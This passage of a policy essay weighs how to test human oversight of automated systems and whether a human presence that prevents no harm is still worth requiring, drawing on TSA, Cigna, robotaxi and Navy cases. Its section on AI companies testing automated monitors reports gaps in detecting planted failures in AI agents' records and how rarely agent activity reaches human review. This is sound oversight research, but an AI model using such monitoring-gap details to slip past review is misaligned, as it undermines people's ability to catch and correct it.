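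Airports' experience also shows that an organisation can run such tests and learn little from them. The GAO, the US government's audit office, found in 2016 that some airports had failed to report their results to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for US airport screening, over six years, partly because of software problems. TSA officials also said they didn't systematically analyse the results for national trends. The GAO has since recorded that the TSA collected the missing results, as the GAO had recommended.

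TSA also sent people through checkpoints with prohibited items. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, it concluded in 2015 that one of its two programmes of such tests had produced unreliable results, with pass rates that were probably too high. That year, ABC News reported that undercover teams from TSA's parent department got weapons or explosives past screeners 95% of the time. Good Morning America reported that a 2017 round went better, though lawmakers still called the results poor.

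The 95% figure can't be compared directly with scores on planted images, because the undercover teams tested the whole checkpoint and may have known its weaknesses. But it is a good reason to have outsiders run some of the tests. The results also have to lead to repairs. According to HSToday, a 2019 GAO review found that TSA had improved its covert testing, but that its new process for fixing the weaknesses it found had not fully worked.

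AI companies have started to test their automatic monitors in this way. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, has planted failures of varying severity in records of real agents' work to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic reviewers miss. Nobody has published a similar test of the companies' own human safety reviewers, who check what the monitors flag, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). (Anthropic's study with planted commands tested people in the role of ordinary users.)

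The paper proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. This is better than testing the reviewers alone, because even a perfect reviewer can't catch a flaw that no monitor sends them. The paper estimates that less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review.

### Response drills

A planted error tests whether an overseer notices a problem, while a drill tests whether the overseer can then act in time. In a drill, an inspector might announce that an AI agent is deleting customer records and time how long the company takes to stop it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends logging such drills and checking that people can halt the system before the harm would occur.

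A drill can reveal a stop button that doesn't work, an employee without the right password, or a night shift with nobody on call. But a drill that starts with an alarm doesn't test whether anyone would notice trouble without one. The Uber driver in Tempe responded promptly to a clear warning but failed to notice the pedestrian in time.

Companies can easily prepare for an announced drill by bringing in extra staff, so an inspector should give no warning. The inspector should also sometimes simulate many problems at once. Someone who calls Waymo's emergency line on a quiet afternoon would learn little about how long callers would wait during another power cut.

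*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* suggests splitting response time into three parts: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to the repair. An inspector could then see where a delay occurs. If most of the delay is flags waiting for review, the company may need more reviewers. A slow repair suggests that the reviewers lack the tools or authority to act.

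A drill is the most direct way to check an overseer's claim to be "immediately available", because it measures how many minutes the overseer takes to respond. There is little direct evidence, however, that drills reduce harm from AI systems.

### Checking a random sample

An independent reviewer can also redo a random sample of decisions that the overseer has already approved. Any machine errors this turns up are real ones, so nobody has to guess what realistic errors look like, as they do when planting them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that AI companies do something similar with research their systems produce. For randomly selected outputs, they would record whether a person had reviewed the work, what defects it had, how severe they were, and whether anyone found them during the review or only later.

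The second reviewer shouldn't know the first decision, and preferably shouldn't work for the same company. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor insured through Cigna, appealed when the company refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although the test had found one. An outside doctor then ruled the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

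A company could cheat by choosing which cases go into the sample, so the inspector should draw it. Random samples are poor at finding rare errors. If an overseer misses errors in 1% of decisions, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those decisions. If the rate is one in 10,000, the inspector would need a sample of about 30,000 for the same chance. An inspector looking for rare disasters should take extra cases from the riskiest kinds of decision, or rely more on planted errors.

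Appeals give an inspector a sample of decisions that have already been reviewed a second time, but the sample is biased. In 2023, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Cigna about figures showing that reviewers had overturned about 80% of a group of appealed refusals to approve care in advance. According to ProPublica, she argued that if the figures were typical of Cigna's commercial plans, PXDX was making patients pay for care that their insurance should cover. But people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the rate could be much lower if every refusal were reviewed.

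Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX refusal. At that rate, nobody would have looked again at about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals in early 2022. An inspector could have drawn 300 of the refusals at random and asked independent doctors to decide them from the patients' full files. If the doctors disagreed with 60 of them (an invented figure), the inspector could estimate that Cigna had wrongly refused between 47,000 and 75,000 claims. At 20 minutes a file, the check would take 100 hours, about as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on all 300,000.

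## Is a human presence that prevents no harm still worth requiring?

Suppose an inspector plants errors, checks random samples and finds that a company's overseers catch almost nothing. The government could fix the requirement, repeal it, or keep it unchanged because people want a human involved for reasons other than safety. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a person in the loop, and several don't depend on catching errors. The person may be there to answer for the outcome, to show respect for those affected, to preserve a job or to slow the system down. A requirement that prevents little or no harm might still serve one of these purposes.

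### Someone to answer for the outcome

After an automated system harms someone, the victim may want a person to explain what happened, or a person to punish. The overseer needs less to give an explanation than to deserve punishment. Crootof and colleagues point out that someone who justifies a decision needs insight into how the machine reached it, but doesn't need the ability to change it. Punishment is fair only if the overseer had enough power, information and time to decide differently.

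Accountability is an awkward defence of requiring a human presence that prevents no harm. If the overseer couldn't have prevented the harm, punishing them is unfair. If they could have prevented it but didn't look, punishment may be fair, but the threat of it evidently didn't make them look. A harsher threat might make overseers look, but the requirement would then prevent harm and wouldn't need this defence.

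Crootof and colleagues describe how the US Navy punished a captain for an accident that the design of his ship's controls helped cause. The captain of the destroyer USS McCain put its error-prone touchscreen steering into manual mode, which removed several safeguards without his knowledge. The notice showing which station had control was in such small type that neither helmsman realised it was the wrong station. The ship collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences. Punishing the captain did not fix the display. The Navy later decided to bring back physical wheels and throttles after surveying its crews.

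### Respect for the person affected

Some lawyers, particularly in Europe, argue that a machine should not make important decisions about people because this treats them as objects. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the argument. In the strong version, a human makes the decision more humane simply by being human. In the weaker version, the human matters because of what they do, such as considering unusual circumstances or letting the person affected argue back.

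Only the strong version could justify a presence that changes nothing, but it is hard to accept when a doctor signs 50 insurance refusals in 10 seconds with no more information about the patients than the software has. The weaker version is more convincing, but an overseer who listens to people will probably also catch some errors, so the requirement would no longer be ceremonial.

Criminal sentencing may be an exception. Crootof and colleagues suggest that it might be worth keeping a human judge even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately, and France bans automated decisions in its courts. A defendant can reasonably want to be sentenced by someone who has to hear them and give reasons, even if the sentence would be the same. This argument doesn't extend to systems like those that predict which sewers need maintenance, because nobody's dignity depends on whether a person or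 a machine makes that prediction.

A human presence can also make a decision seem more acceptable than it should. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate as AI became more involved, although the source of the data mattered far more. If that is right, an agency could make a bad system seem more acceptable by adding a person who has no influence over it.

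### Honest consent

A patient who chooses a surgeon agrees to let that surgeon operate. If the surgeon leaves and a resident finishes without the patient's knowledge, the patient has undergone something they didn't agree to, even if the operation goes perfectly. According to the American Society of Plastic Surgeons, the Boston Globe reported that none of the patients in its investigation, or their surviving relatives, had known that their surgeons were working on other cases at the same time.

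The Senate Finance Committee's staff reviewed 14 hospital consent forms for their 2016 report, and only three plainly stated that the operation would overlap with another.

Disclosure could replace presence as a way of being honest with patients. Weeks before the operation, a hospital could tell the patient which parts the surgeon expects to miss, who will do them, and how much longer the patient would have to wait for a surgeon with no overlapping operation. A patient who then accepts the overlap hasn't been misled, and telling patients costs much less than keeping surgeons in the room. Timing matters because someone who first learns this on the morning of surgery can hardly look for another surgeon. An emergency patient may have no choice at all.

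Disclosure can't replace presence as a safety measure, because a patient who has signed a clear disclosure form still needs somebody in the room who can clamp an artery.

It also works less well for AI, because the people at risk often aren't the ones who consent. A robotaxi passenger can see the empty driver's seat and decline the ride, but a pedestrian crossing the road has no such choice. A job applicant who learns that software screens the applications can avoid it only by not applying.

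### Jobs

Crootof and colleagues use the term "warm body" for a person whose presence protects a job. For this aim, it is largely irrelevant how well that person does the work or whether they affect the result at all. The Minneapolis proposal for paid monitors in robotaxis was partly about jobs, and drivers' unions in New York have campaigned against the spread of robotaxis, according to Rogelberg.

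The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, whom Crootof and colleagues discuss, argues that people need meaningful work for their self-worth and for the governance of their communities, and that their wages support the wider economy. His point about wages applies to any paid job, but his point about meaningful work applies poorly to ceremonial jobs. A monitor who sits in a robotaxi all day and can prevent almost nothing earns an income but gets little of what makes work satisfying.

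Protecting a job can also harm the people the system serves. Crootof and colleagues give the examples of doctors who injure more patients by staying involved and human truck drivers who have more accidents than automated trucks would. In such cases, keeping the human leads to more injuries on top of the expense of the overseer's wages.

### A brake on automation

A person who slows a system down can be useful even if they never reject anything. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could require human approval of individual trades to reduce the risks of high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. The cost of employing people can also slow the spread of a new technology, giving governments time to learn how it fails.

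How much a human presence requirement slows automation by adding cost depends on the job. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a 10-minute review adds $10 to each decision. A review of 1.2 seconds, the average time Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each refusal, adds two cents. Requiring a ceremonial review of desk decisions therefore slows automation very little, and even less as reviewers become less attentive. A monitor in every robotaxi costs the same whether or not the monitor watches the road, so that requirement slows automation a great deal.

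Like China's fixed ratio of remote officers to cars, though, a monitor in every car doesn't reward a company for making its cars safer.

### False reassurance

A ceremonial requirement may also do harm. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes an argument that has four main steps:

1. People can't reliably provide the oversight that these policies demand.
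2. Policymakers and the public nevertheless treat the human overseer as a reason to accept a risky system.
3. Governments therefore adopt systems that they should have repaired or rejected.
4. When a system does harm, frontline workers take the blame instead of the leaders who chose it and the companies that built it.

To support the first step, Green cites evidence that people tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse. Judges, for example, have often overridden risk scores in punitive and racially biased ways.

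The first step is too sweeping, though, because human review sometimes helps. A Michigan computer system called MIDAS accused people of unemployment fraud and, if they didn't answer, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report an error rate of 93% when the system worked alone and 44% when a person reviewed the case. The gap is large, but the reviewed cases may have differed from the others. Green could reply that a system shouldn't be running if 44% of its accusations are wrong even after review. After a lawsuit, Michigan agreed to involve a person in every fraud decision.

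The second step is easier to support. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. If the score can't change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the judge's discretion doesn't resolve the court's worries about errors and bias.

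The court's position is less contradictory than Green suggests, because a score could affect some sentences without determining any of them. But the court was probably too confident that judges can control how much weight they give the score. In experiments that Green cites, seeing a risk score made judges, law students and members of the public give risk more weight relative to other considerations.

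The third step has the weakest support. Green shows that officials defend controversial systems by pointing to human oversight, but not that they would have rejected those systems without that defence. An agency under pressure to cut costs might have found another justification.

Green illustrates the fourth step with the case of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but the chief and the companies were responsible for giving them such an unreliable tool.

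Green also argues that better overseers wouldn't solve the whole problem. If a surveillance system violates people's rights even when it identifies them correctly, an overseer who removes every error makes the system harder to oppose. This is a good reason not to treat oversight as enough to justify using a system, but it doesn't justify removing a capable overseer from one that is otherwise acceptable.

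Green would instead make agencies justify a system before they use it. They would have to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that any proposed human oversight works. Showing only that somebody would sign each decision would not be enough. Agencies would then need approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

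### Blame for the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the nearest human operator can take misplaced blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

The argument starts from the fact that many people share control of an automated system, including its designers, managers and regulators. But after an accident, journalists and officials often focus on whoever was at the controls. If that person had only limited control, they get too much of the blame and the others get too little.

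In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and operators concluded from a misleading reading that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed "human error", although managers had ignored a recurring fault in the pipes for weeks.

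Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up instead of lowering it. The stall warning stopped when the angle became extreme and restarted whenever a pilot began to correct it, so the right action set off an alarm. News reports emphasised the pilots' confusion, though Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. Similarly, within days of the Tempe crash, a newspaper reported that the local police chief thought Uber was probably not at fault and the backup driver might face charges.

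Elish accepts that these operators made serious mistakes, but objects to the way their mistakes overshadowed everyone else's. It is hard to say how much blame they deserved, because there is no agreed way to divide it. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of detecting the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became widely known.

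Experiments partly support Elish. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,800 people to consider a harmful mistake by a two-member team at a bank, without showing which member caused it. On a 100-point scale, people held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI system than when it was another human, even when they imagined themselves as the human. The scenarios were all about bank loans, and real accidents may provoke stronger reactions.

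In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that people blamed whichever party broke a norm, and blamed humans and machines to a similar degree. People may still blame the human more when they can't tell who was at fault. If so, a detailed log of what the machine and the overseer each did might prevent some misplaced blame.

If Elish is right, requiring a ceremonial human presence adds someone to blame without adding control. It may also mean that the people best able to prevent the next accident escape blame. According to Crootof and colleagues, US judges regularly hold the human in the loop liable for robot accidents, rather than the people who designed or deployed the robots.

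### Stated aims and hidden ones

Crootof and colleagues offer a partial answer to Green and Elish. A requirement is less likely to mislead people or shift blame unfairly if lawmakers specify what the person is there to do. For example, a hospital could employ someone to explain an algorithm's decisions to patients, without claiming that this person checks the decisions or holding the person liable for errors.

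The public can judge such a requirement by its stated aim. If the aim is to protect jobs, people can ask how many jobs it saves and at what cost. If lawmakers claim that it improves safety when they mainly want to protect jobs, people end up debating the wrong question. Crootof and colleagues note that better software might address the safety concern but would do nothing for the workers.

A false claim of safety can also cause harm directly. A city that believes a monitor will prevent crashes may demand less testing of the cars, and a passenger may take a ride they would otherwise refuse. If a car crashes, the monitor may face charges for failing to prevent it, even though hardly anyone could have.

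Lawmakers may have several aims at once, as in Minneapolis. A useful test is whether they would still want the requirement if a good trial showed that it prevented no accidents. If they would, they should justify it by their other aims.

### Cheaper ways to the same ends

Making companies pay for the harm caused by the systems they run could achieve much of what accountability is for. It would also give them a reason to find out whether their overseers are useful. In the earlier refund example, an alert employee prevented $20,000 of net harm a month, while one who noticed only 10% of errors prevented none. If the shop had to pay for all the harm and each employee cost $5,000 a month, it would keep the first but have to retrain or replace the second.

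But companies often avoid paying in full. *Humans Outside the Loop* describes how contracts that limit liability can distance AI developers from the harm their products cause and make it harder for injured people to recover money. It proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. Even then, a small company might go bankrupt before paying for a disaster, so a government might also have to require insurance.

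The other aims have cheaper alternatives too, though each has a weakness.

| Aim | Alternative to a ceremonial presence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for the person affected | A right to contest the decision before someone who can change it | Helps only people who complain |
| Honest consent | Early, plain disclosure and a real alternative | Doesn't protect bystanders or emergency patients |
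| Jobs | A fee on automated services that pays for displaced workers' training and lost income | Later governments can cut the payments |
| Slower automation | A limit on the number of systems in use | Regulators have to choose the limit and resist lobbying |

If the aim is to protect drivers' incomes, paying them directly could be much better than requiring monitors. If 1,000 robotaxis each ran for 3,000 hours a year with a monitor paid $16 an hour, the monitors would cost $48 million a year. A city with the power to do so could instead collect that sum from the companies and pay it to displaced drivers, who would then have those three million hours for training or other work. A smaller fee might therefore leave them just as well off, although some people would rather earn a wage than receive a payment.

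To slow automation, a regulator could let a company start with 100 cars and add more as it builds a safety record. Unlike a permanent requirement for monitors, this would reward the company for making its cars safer.
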